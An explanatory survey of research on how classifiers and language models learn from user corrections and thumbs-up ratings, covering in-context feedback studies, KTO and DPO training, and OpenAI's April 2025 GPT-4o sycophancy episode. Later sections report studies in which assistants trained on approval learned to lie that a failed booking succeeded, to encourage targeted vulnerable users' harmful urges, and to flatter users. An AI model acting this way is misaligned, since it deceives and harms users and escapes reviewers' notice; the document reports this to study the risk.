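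### Learning from sparse corrections

In a deployed system, users correct only some of the errors, and new kinds of input keep arriving. Grassi tested how well classifiers learn under these conditions, using bank customers' questions sorted into 77 categories. Each classifier first learned 67 categories, then received questions from the other ten, along with the right label whenever it made a mistake. The table shows how accurate some classifiers were at the end, and how many corrections they needed before they got 10% of the new kinds of question right.

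| Classifier | Accuracy on new categories | Accuracy on old categories | Corrections needed to reach 10% on new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, no updates | 0% | 95.2% | Never reached |
| Simple classifier, one online step per correction | 54.4% | 92.8% | 841 |
| Language model with small trainable add-ons | 77.1% | 10.8% | Not reported |
| Logistic regression from the online-learning library river | 86.7% | 0% | 45 |
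| kNN-LM, which combines a fixed classifier with stored examples | 82.3% | 96.3% | 60 |
| Grassi's system, which uses only stored examples | 88.7% | 95.4% | 38 |

The simple online classifier had the most inertia, needing 841 corrections to get a tenth of the new questions right. River's logistic regression learned quickly but forgot everything it had learned about the old categories, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. The language model also forgot most of what it had learned about them, because each correction changed parts of the network that every category depended on.

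The last two classifiers avoided this trade-off by storing each corrected question and comparing new questions with the stored ones. A correction then strongly affects similar questions and has little effect on the rest. Grassi designed one of these systems, but the other, kNN-LM, is an earlier method by other researchers and also did well. The memory has to be large enough, however. A version of Grassi's system that kept only the latest 100 examples scored 98.8% on the new categories and 1.4% on the old ones.

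When users corrected only one error in ten, most of the classifiers learned nothing about the new categories. Only river's logistic regression and Grassi's system improved on them, and only Grassi's system also kept its accuracy on the old categories. It scored 65.5% on the new categories and 95.6% on the old ones. The benchmark tests only the learning of new categories. A correction that contradicts many stored examples of an existing category might take effect more slowly, as it does in naive Bayes.

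Treating every uncorrected label as approved also causes trouble in retraining, because the model learns its own mistakes. Lockhart and colleagues' SURF algorithm compares the labels that several people give to the same items to estimate how often each user is too busy to respond. If a user leaves a label unchanged when the other evidence suggests it is wrong, the algorithm raises its estimate for that user and gives their silence less weight. In simulations with handwritten digits, SURF recovered the true labels better than standard methods for combining people's answers, which don't account for silence.

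Developers can also learn which users to ignore, but this takes time. *Some people aren't worth listening to* (2020) simulated naive Bayes classifiers that a developer retrains regularly on feedback from a team. The classifiers did better when they used everyone's feedback for the first three rounds and filtered out unreliable people only after that.

A system can also learn from corrections without changing the underlying model. *Jev-DLC* (2026) describes a method for systems that choose one action from a list. It keeps a tally of the actions that users preferred and adjusts each action's score by

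λ log((n + α) / (N + αK))

where n is the number of past corrections in favour of that kind of action, N is the total number of corrections, K is the number of kinds on the list, α is a smoothing constant like the one in naive Bayes, and λ sets how much the tally counts. With α = 1, the first correction makes the smoothed share of the preferred kind twice that of a kind with no corrections. If all the corrections favour the same kind, the ninth raises the ratio only from 9 to 10. The method also gets some information from confirmations, by recording that the user preferred the accepted action to the one the system had ranked next.

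A user's correction changes a classifier more when each user has a separate model, because other people's examples don't dilute it. *Agent-Based User-Adaptive Filtering for Categorized Harassing Communication* (2026) compared a single filter for harassing tweets, trained on the majority's choices, with filters trained on each person's own choices. The personal filters predicted people's choices better in almost all cases.

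The drawback is that a personal model starts with very little data. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), which adapts language models to individual users, warns that updating a user's profile from only one or two examples can be unstable, so it recommends using shared settings until enough reliable examples accumulate. In its tests, randomly corrupting 30% of the feedback had little effect, lowering one measure of text quality from 0.476 to 0.468. But random errors partly cancel out, and the test didn't cover the bias that arises when users choose which outputs to correct.

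## Telling a language model only that it is wrong

A language model generates each reply from its weights, which are numbers set during training, and its context, which is the text it receives as input, including the conversation so far. A correction typed into a chat changes only the context, unless the developer later trains the model on the conversation. If the model gives Monday as the day of a meeting and the user writes "No, the meeting is on Tuesday", the application adds the user's sentence to the context, and the model generates its next reply from the longer text. The correction can therefore take effect at once, but its effect normally ends with the conversation. In a new chat, the context no longer contains the correction, and the model may give Monday again.

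### Keeping a correction after the conversation

An application can make a correction last by storing it. *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) describes an academic search tool that saves the user's wording whenever they correct a generated text. Each time the tool regenerates the text, it adds the saved wording to the prompt with an instruction to use it exactly.

Corrections made in passing are harder to store. *MindMemOS* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, notes that they are easily lost after a session because people make them in ordinary conversation. The system looks for such remarks and has to estimate how long each one will matter. "The meeting is on Tuesday" applies to one meeting, while "I don't eat meat" applies to every later recipe.

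Mistakes that an agent saves in its notes also last. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested what happens when a user takes back a claim after the agent has saved it. Having the agent edit its notes worked better than retracting the claim in conversation. It lowered the failure rate on later tasks from 35.3% to 30.3% for one agent and from 36.5% to 31.6% for another.

Even within one conversation, a remark helps only if the model interprets it as the user intended. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, give the example of a user who responds to a long explanation with "be concise". One leading model shortened the explanation, while another replied that it would be concise but left the explanation unchanged. According to *In-Place Feedback* (2025), models in long dialogues kept the correct parts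 of their answers but incorporated new feedback less well. They did better when the user edited the answer directly and the model continued from the edited text.

### Separating feedback from another try

If a chatbot gives the right answer after a user says "wrong", it might have done so on a second try anyway, because its replies are partly random. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two measures to separate the effect of feedback from that of chance. Pass@K is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in K independent attempts, each prompted with only the task. Seq@K is the share it solves within K consecutive attempts when it gets feedback after every failure. Each new prompt contains the task, all the earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

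Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on any independent attempt. Its chance of solving it at least once in five attempts is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

If a model has a 20% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. If feedback on the first failure raised the chance to 40% on each later attempt, the overall chance would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.6⁴ = 0.90. If the model instead repeated its first answer every time, the overall chance would stay at 0.20. A model that doesn't use the feedback can therefore do worse than one that starts afresh on each attempt.

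Seq@K depends on the kind of feedback, and Yen and colleagues tested three. Binary feedback gives only a verdict, which in the coding tasks read, "Your previous solution failed the hidden tests. Please revise the code." Raw verifier feedback includes details of the check, such as which tests or grading criteria the attempt failed. Critic feedback is a critique written by a language model, with or without access to the grading criteria.

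The clearest comparison comes from 30 domain-reasoning tasks, in which a model must apply specialist rules and a grader checks its answer against a list of criteria. In one task, the model reviews material for a podcast against 18 requirements. Five models had up to five attempts at each task. For each task, the team took the attempt that met the most criteria and counted how many of the first attempt's failed criteria it met.

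| What the model received before a new attempt | Failed criteria repaired |
|---|---|
| Only the original task | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a verdict that they had failed | 34.4% |
| Its earlier answers and a critique written without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| Its earlier answers and a critique informed by the grading criteria | 73.8% |

Telling the model only that it was wrong repaired 2.1 percentage points fewer criteria than independent retries, with a 95% interval from 11.5 points fewer to 5.8 points more. This doesn't show that the verdict did harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely. A user who saw only the second row might think that saying "wrong" had fixed a third of the faults, when asking again from the start would have fixed about as many.

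The third row shows that a longer remark isn't enough either. A critique helped only when its writer knew what the answer had to contain. The writer didn't need to be a stronger model, since Claude Opus 4.7 met 77.1% of the criteria it had previously failed by using critiques it had written itself with access to the criteria. These critiques reveal part of what the grader checks, so the result applies best to users who know what they want and can say what is missing.

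### When the model can find the fault itself

Being told only that their code was wrong helped some models on programming tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in up to five attempts, averaged over three runs. MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro are sets of Python programming tasks. "Test details" means the model saw up to two failed tests, usually with the expected and actual outputs.

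| Model | Tasks | Independent attempts | Bare verdict | Test details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MBPP Pro | 63.7% | 80.7% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | HumanEval Pro | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | MBPP Pro | 52.6% | 62.2% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | HumanEval Pro | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | MBPP Pro | 59.3% | 58.5% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | HumanEval Pro | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
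| Qwen3 Coder Flash | MBPP Pro | 45.2% | 48.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | HumanEval Pro | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

The verdict raised Sonnet's score by 17 points on one set and 26 on the other. Yen and colleagues attribute this to Sonnet's ability to work out for itself why its code had failed. A programmer who knows that a program contains a bug can look for it by tracing the code line by line, but rereading a task won't reveal a grading criterion that it doesn't mention. The same verdict changed DeepSeek's and Qwen's scores by at most 3.3 points, so the model's ability matters as well as the task.

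The ability to use feedback also differs from the ability to solve a task unaided. On HumanEval Pro, the gap between the best and worst models was 10.8 points with independent attempts and 51.7 with test details. On a set of instruction-following tasks, detailed feedback narrowed the gap from 33.3 points to 6.7. Across 26 pairs of models and task sets, the gain from extra independent attempts was almost uncorrelated with the gain from feedback (−0.08). A developer who wants a model that responds well to corrections therefore has to test it with corrections. When Yen and colleagues chose a model by its independent attempts on ten HumanEval Pro tasks, it went on to solve 70.8% of new tasks with test details, compared with 96.8% when they chose by performance over three attempts with feedback.

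Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, also found that models can often fix faults that they can't find. They gave 34 models 1,000 problems, each with a checklist for grading the answer. When asked to improve their answers without guidance, the models made almost no progress. Claude Opus 4.1 met every item on the checklist for 18.7% of problems at first and 20.8% after five turns. When told which items it had missed, it reached 98.4%. When the researchers gave feedback on only half of the checklist, the models fixed the faults that the feedback covered but still struggled with the others. A user who mentions one fault therefore shouldn't assume that the model will also look for the rest.

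Factual questions leave even less to work out, because a model can't derive a name it doesn't know. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the effect of an objection from the effect of any answer supplied with it. When users said "I think that's wrong" without giving an answer, the small open models in the study often abandoned correct answers but rarely corrected wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B still had 81 wrong answers after the user asked it to answer again. Further requests corrected two of them and starting a new chat corrected none, whereas supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

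However, much of that repair came from copying the user's answer. Tran found that the models also copied plausible wrong answers from users. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has recognised a mistake, and a user who doesn't know the right answer can't tell a repair from a new error.

### Why models repeat a rejected answer

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave each model up to ten attempts at a question, with feedback after every wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions, the models often kept returning to the same one or two options. The researchers had expected that models might succeed by elimination, since with four options, three rejections leave only the right one. On competition mathematics problems, Llama 4 Maverick ended with 73.3% correct when a stronger model explained its errors, 26.7 points more than when it was told only "The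 answer is wrong!"

Even with good explanations, the best models stayed 15% to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached on the mathematics problems by using all the feedback. Jiang and colleagues tested several possible causes, including overconfidence and familiarity with the subject, but none explained the models' resistance to feedback.

Part of the cause may lie in how developers train models to reason. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, studied models trained with rewards for solving a problem in one attempt. Such training concentrates probability on a few answers. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two independent attempts will match with probability

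0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

If the probability is split evenly between two answers, the chance of a repeat is only 0.5. The more training has narrowed a model's answers, the more often the model will repeat itself if it makes no use of the earlier failure. One such model gave exactly the same answer five times in a row on about 70% of the problems it failed.

The researchers then trained a small model on conversations in which the only feedback was a request to try again. In one version, they also penalized repeated answers. The training raised the model's success over several turns by up to 14%. Klissarov and colleagues got a similar result with more informative feedback, training Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems while a second model that knew the solutions gave hints without revealing them. The trained model used hints on hard problems almost as well as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the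 improvement carried over to coding and puzzles. Models therefore use feedback poorly at least partly because of how they were trained, and newer models may do better than the ones in these studies.

### Revisions that ignore feedback or break what worked

Specific feedback doesn't guarantee a useful revision. Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to classify 842 revisions that models had made after receiving such feedback. It classified 44% as addressing all of the feedback, 34% as addressing some of it and 22% as addressing none. These labels come from a model, but a second Claude model gave the same label to 80% of a sample.

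In coding, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the failed attempt before them, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. In one task, the failed test showed the function name that the code needed. Qwen identified the mismatch in its fourth attempt but attributed it to a copying error in the task and kept the old name. Sonnet changed the name and passed on its second attempt.

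Other revisions changed the wrong part of the answer. In one task, the model had to act as an adviser on side jobs and decline unrelated questions. The user asked whether AI had made painting irrelevant, and the feedback was that the model should have declined to answer. GPT-5.2 still answered the question in every revision and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions.

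A revision can also address everything in the feedback and still fail because it breaks something that worked before. In the podcast task, GPT-5.2's first four answers failed four, three, two and one requirements respectively. Its fifth fixed the remaining failure, a damaging generalisation about a group of people, but also proposed rewrites of material it should have referred to someone else. This broke a requirement that the previous two answers had met, so the model never passed. Failures of this kind were most common in tasks with many criteria and less common in coding.

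Results also depend on what the application keeps in the context. Developers can save space by replacing earlier attempts with a summary. When Yen and colleagues did this, success fell by 14.4 points on a set of medical tasks and by 6.1 points on the domain-reasoning tasks, but hardly changed in coding. A user's clear correction early in a long conversation may therefore lose some of its effect once the application shortens that exchange.

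### The dispute over users' remarks

Most of these experiments used feedback from programs or from models that had the answer. Feedback from real users is often vaguer, and researchers disagree about how much it helps.

Liu and colleagues (2025) took conversations from chat logs in which a user had expressed dissatisfaction with a reply. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two new replies: one that took the user's remark into account and one that answered the original request from scratch. They then scored both with a reward model, a program that rates replies. In logs from a site where people compare chatbots, the reply that used the remark scored higher in 48% of cases when the reward model's input included the remark, and in 19% when it didn't. In logs of more everyday use, the figures were 44% and 9%.

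The lower scores are partly expected, because a scorer given only the original request can't account for what the user asked for afterwards. But even when the scorer was also given the user's remark, using that remark worked no better than having the stronger model start again.

Training on the new replies also gave mixed results. The team trained two small models on each kind of reply and tested them on two sets of questions. On short questions written by researchers, training on replies that used the remarks gave better scores in three of four comparisons and almost the same score in the fourth. On longer questions from real users, it gave worse scores in all four, in one case 31.8 instead of 51.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer questions state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely.

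Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) reply that the remarks do help and that automated judges miss the benefit. They checked whether a revision resolved the user's particular complaint, rather than which reply was better overall. Of 1,000 complaints from real conversations, a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) resolved 70% without seeing the complaint and 89% after seeing it. A small model (Qwen3-8B) went from 26% to 53%.

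They then looked at the cases where only the revision that used the complaint resolved it. A judge model comparing the two revisions should have chosen that one every time, but it did so in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. The judge seemed to favour improvements in style, which were more common in revisions made without feedback. It also had trouble with faults that a model could not find alone. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose the right one 87.7% of the time if it had been able to fix the fault unaided, and 72.2% if it had needed feedback.

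To test this with known errors, the team planted mistakes in 500 good answers, mostly about programming and mathematics, by changes such as reversing a condition or removing an essential detail. They also compared telling the model how to fix the error, telling it what the problem was, and telling it only that the answer was wrong.

| Feedback | Large model fixed | Small model fixed |
|---|---|---|
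| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only "wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The bare verdict helped here, but only about a third as much as the full correction. Conditions favoured it, because the comparison group didn't know that the answer contained an error and the large model could find most of the errors unaided, much as Sonnet could in coding. For the large model, "wrong" raised the share of errors fixed by about six points for three types of error but lowered it by 5.2 points when the answer reversed cause and effect. The team tested the two weaker levels on only 400 answers each, so these small differences are uncertain.

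The results from real conversations are less reliable than those from planted errors, because they depend on a model's judgment of whether a revision resolved the complaint. The team checked these judgments against human ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real complaints, based on 63 cases. The rise from 70% to 89% could therefore be much larger or smaller if people judged the revisions.

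The two teams also measured different things. A revision can do exactly what the user asked and still be a worse reply overall, so users' remarks could resolve complaints without raising general quality. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also removed complaints that reflected one person's preferences. Their human annotators said they couldn't rule out new errors in the revisions, because the replies were long and covered many subjects.

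## Training language models on users' verdicts

A remark typed into a chat normally affects only that conversation. But if the developer trains the model on users' feedback, the model's weights change, which changes the replies everyone gets. Suppose an assistant gives Monday as the day of a meeting and the user clicks thumbs down. The click doesn't change the assistant at the time, but the developer may later use it, along with many thousands of others, in a training run.

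### From a click to new weights

The application logs each click with the prompt and the reply. The developer then filters the log, for example by removing abusive conversations, which leaves a list of prompts, replies and labels. Only the few users who choose to click contribute to this list, so it has the biases of any volunteer sample.

The developer can use the list to train a reward model that predicts how users would rate a reply, and then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Alternatively, the developer can use a direct objective, a formula that turns the labels straight into changes to the assistant's weights.

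When users rate replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down, the reward model can be a classifier that estimates the probability p of a thumbs up. Its training loss is −log p for a reply that got a thumbs up and −log(1 − p) for one that got a thumbs down. Once trained, it can score replies that no user has seen. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original model, which helps keep the text grammatical.

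*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether users will give a reply a "love" reaction. Across ten past updates to a live assistant, the predicted rate of these reactions correlated with the actual rate at r = 0.95. But a model can predict reactions well without measuring how good a reply is. The paper warns that using this reward model alone would give too much weight to a positive tone, and recommends combining it with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

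### Learning from single verdicts

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give a direct objective that needs only a good or bad label for each reply. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who described how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Training tries to minimise the average, over all labelled replies, of

λ_y − v(x, y)

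where x is the prompt, y is the reply, and v is the value of the reply:

v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good reply

v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad reply

The other symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | log(π_θ(y\|x) / π_ref(y\|x)), the log of how many times more likely the reply is now than under the reference model |
| π_θ, π_ref | The model in training, and the reference model, a fixed copy from before this training |
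| z₀ | The reference point: the average of r over the replies the model now tends to give, known as the KL divergence |
| σ | The logistic function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 |
| β | How quickly the value levels off as r moves away from z₀; 0.1 by default |
| λ_D, λ_U | The weights of good and bad replies, both 1 by default; λ_y is whichever applies to the reply |

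For example, a reply of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) might get a thumbs up. Before training, r and z₀ are both 0, so v is σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If training makes each token 5% more likely, r becomes 100 × log(1.05) = 4.88. If z₀ also rises to 1, v becomes σ(0.1 × (4.88 − 1)) = 0.60 and the loss falls to 0.40. If the reply had got a thumbs down, the same changes would have raised the loss to 0.60, and training would push the reply's probability back down.

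The reference point stops the model from lowering the loss through indiscriminate changes. If z₀ had also risen to 4.88, the loss would still be 0.5. The model therefore has to learn what sets the good replies apart. Computing z₀ exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the reply to a different prompt.

The logistic function also limits the influence of extreme cases. When r is 50 above or below z₀, the push on r is about 38 times weaker than when the two are equal. If a reply has a thumbs up but the model has come to give it a very low probability, the label may be a mistake, and it has little effect on KTO training. The drawback is that a correct label that is hard to learn may also have little effect.

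When one kind of label is more common, developers can adjust how much each good or bad reply counts in training. The recommended setting makes the total weight of the good replies 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, if each bad reply has a weight (λ_U) of 1, the recommended weight for each good reply (λ_D) is between 2.5 and 3.75.

### Single verdicts and pairs

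Many developers train on pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for pairs, the loss is

−log σ(β(r_w − r_l))

where r_w and r_l are the values of r for the preferred and the rejected reply. The loss falls as the gap between them widens. To collect such data from users, a product has to show two replies and ask for a choice, whereas a thumb needs only the reply that the user was reading anyway.

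Comparing a pair of replies to the same prompt cancels out the prompt's difficulty. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that positive feedback is far easier to earn on a simple maths problem than on a hard coding task. A thumbs down on a reply to a hard prompt may therefore reflect the prompt's difficulty more than the reply's quality.

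KTO nevertheless did as well as DPO or better on models with 1 to 30 billion weights. On a set of school maths problems, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. In another test, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one reply per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. A judge model rated the KTO-trained model's replies above a reference answer 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a model trained with DPO on the full pairs, a difference within the margin of error. These results show that single labels can be enough. But the labels came from research datasets of preferences, so the results don't show whether volunteers' clicks in a product would be as useful.

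Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback is already binary, and DPO when pairs are available and contain few mistakes or contradictions. When people disagree about two replies, KTO with its default weights shifts the model towards the majority's choice, while DPO can, in the worst case, favour the minority's. Following the majority also has a drawback, because everyone who uses the model then gets the reply that most raters liked.

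### Training on what users write

Users' messages contain more detail than their clicks. Luo and colleagues give the example of two comments, one calling a reply redundant but correct and the other calling it compact but full of typos. Both might become a score of 0.8, although they call for opposite changes. Their method trains a model to produce each reply from the prompt and the comment it received, so the model learns which kinds of reply attract which comments. A user can then ask for a reply that fits a favourable comment. In pilot experiments, the method matched or beat those that use scores.

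Useful comments in users' messages are mixed with a lot of other text. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. The model classified 26.5% of them as new attempts at a request with some feedback, and 1.25% as praise. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on follow-up messages from the same collection, reports that about 86% of the neutral follow-ups were new requests unrelated to the previous reply.

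Jin and colleagues turned the feedback into pairs. A model rewrote each unsatisfactory reply using what the user had said next, and DPO then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. They also gave the model a summary of each user's tastes. To see how much the users' remarks contributed, they trained another model on rewrites made without the remarks. A judge model compared the results with ChatGPT's original replies:

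| Model | Preferred to ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.5% |
| Trained on rewrites made without users' remarks | 46.3% |
| Trained on rewrites made with users' remarks | 52.0% |

About 14 of the 19.5 points gained did not depend on the content of the remarks, although users' dissatisfaction still determined which replies to rewrite. On AlpacaEval, a general test of reply quality, the two trained models scored almost the same, at 34.7% and 35.2%. The remarks seem to have helped mainly in giving particular users what they wanted.

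Filtering mattered even more. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Without this step, the gain on the user-based test was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. Such a filter may also discard good repairs, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that automated judges can miss them.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid both rewrites and reward models. They have the model reconsider its own reply in the light of the user's next message. For each token in the reply, they compute

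A = log(p_after / p_before)

where p_before is the probability the model originally gave the token, and p_after is its probability once the model has also seen the user's next message. Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes but adds that water is wet, and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. If the complaint lowers the probability of the first extra token from 0.5 to 0.05, A is log(0.05/0.5) = −2.3. Training then discourages the extra words but not the "yes", whereas a thumbs down would have applied to the whole reply. When the user's next message is about something else, A stays close to zero and the model hardly changes.

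After training on 14,000 real conversations, the open model Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, with its AlpacaEval score rising from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard maths and coding prompts. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged replies halved its AlpacaEval score, partly because older models had written many of them. These conversations were selected because they contained feedback. When trained on randomly selected conversations, Qwen3-8B gained less and lost 0.6 points on the hard prompts.

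Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish helpful corrections from attempts to make the model misbehave. If a user repeatedly rewards misleading answers, training will make the model more likely to give them.

### Learning to win approval

Training on approval can go wrong even when nobody intends harm, because users sometimes approve of replies that are bad for them or that they can't check. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used repeated rounds of KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

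In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges, such as to take drugs, and some rewarded it for encouraging them to act on these urges. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Such behaviour is easy to miss. If 2% of conversations involve these users, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 13% chance of seeing none of them (0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13). Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often showed no change.

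Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about the booking, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. The researchers had designed the settings so that harmful replies could earn the most approval. The experiment therefore shows what training can do when users approve of harmful replies, but not how often real users do so.

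### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, ChatGPT had a related problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

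The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. Adding the thumbs score at a weight of 0.2 gives the frank reply a total of 0.88 and the flattering one 0.78. Raising that weight to 0.5 changes the totals to 1.00 and 1.05, so the flattering reply now scores higher.

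Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were probably only one cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI described its account of the causes as an early assessment. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

OpenAI's checks before the release also relied partly on users' approval. The company tried the update on a small number of users and compared measures including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Counting thumbs-up ratings is unlikely to reveal that a model has learned to get them through flattery, and OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

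Afterwards, the company said it would add such tests, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to experts' impressions. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users, but did not say it would stop training on ratings. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, had focused too much on short-term feedback, and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. These were its stated practices and plans in spring 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

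Such behaviour may also have sources other than users' ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Versions without assistant training rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected. The behaviour appeared in every version with assistant training, including those trained only to imitate example replies, so removing preference training alone might not remove it.

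### Nightly training on users' reactions

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when a model learns from its users every night, rather than in a single release like the GPT-4o update. The experiments used versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt in words. A judge then chose which attempts the model should learn from, and at night the model trained to repeat them. There were 127 runs, which Kongsilp calls lives, lasting up to a year.

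Most took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the smaller model started with a score of about 13 out of 100 on purchases that were not part of its training. The first experiment compared four judges with no training at all:

| How the judge decided which attempts to accept | Average score after 14 days |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
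| The model's own opinion | 27.0 |
| The model's own opinion after hearing the user | 23.1 |
| No training | 14.2 |

The judge that used verdicts never accepted a failure, but it accepted at most seven attempts per life, and two of its five lives barely improved. Models that judged themselves improved quickly and then got worse. In a separate set of year-long lives, models that judged themselves after hearing the user peaked at about 52 on day 6 and ended the year at 5.

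Kongsilp then used a separate small model as the judge. Its input was the request and the user's reaction, but not the result, and it stayed fixed during a life. With users who reacted more like real people, the judge's second version scored politeness as approval. When one shopper got nothing, thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left, the judge gave the attempt the top score. In three of the five lives, the assistant learned from such attempts on the first night, and its scores fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered.

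The third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. This reduced the share of polite complaints and give-ups that it classified as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of five lives scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached with the true outcome. But clear approval was rare, so these lives learned from only about two attempts a day, at most 10% of which were failures. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, and Kongsilp doesn't know why.

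Across 97 lives, models tended to score lower on day 14 when failures made up a larger share of their lessons in the first 14 days. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.81, or −0.61 without the lives that used the true outcome. Kongsilp notes that the relationship is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

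The first night gives better evidence because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives with a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended at 0 to 3. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or higher. The task may have made collapse unusually easy, because most of what the models learned in WebShop was to complete a purchase.

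Reading users' reactions more accurately doesn't help if the users don't know what happened. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the agent changes records in a database that the simulated customer can't see. The judge correctly recognised the customers' thanks, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. In one case, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights and thanked it even though it hadn't completed the task. After 30 days, the larger model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%.

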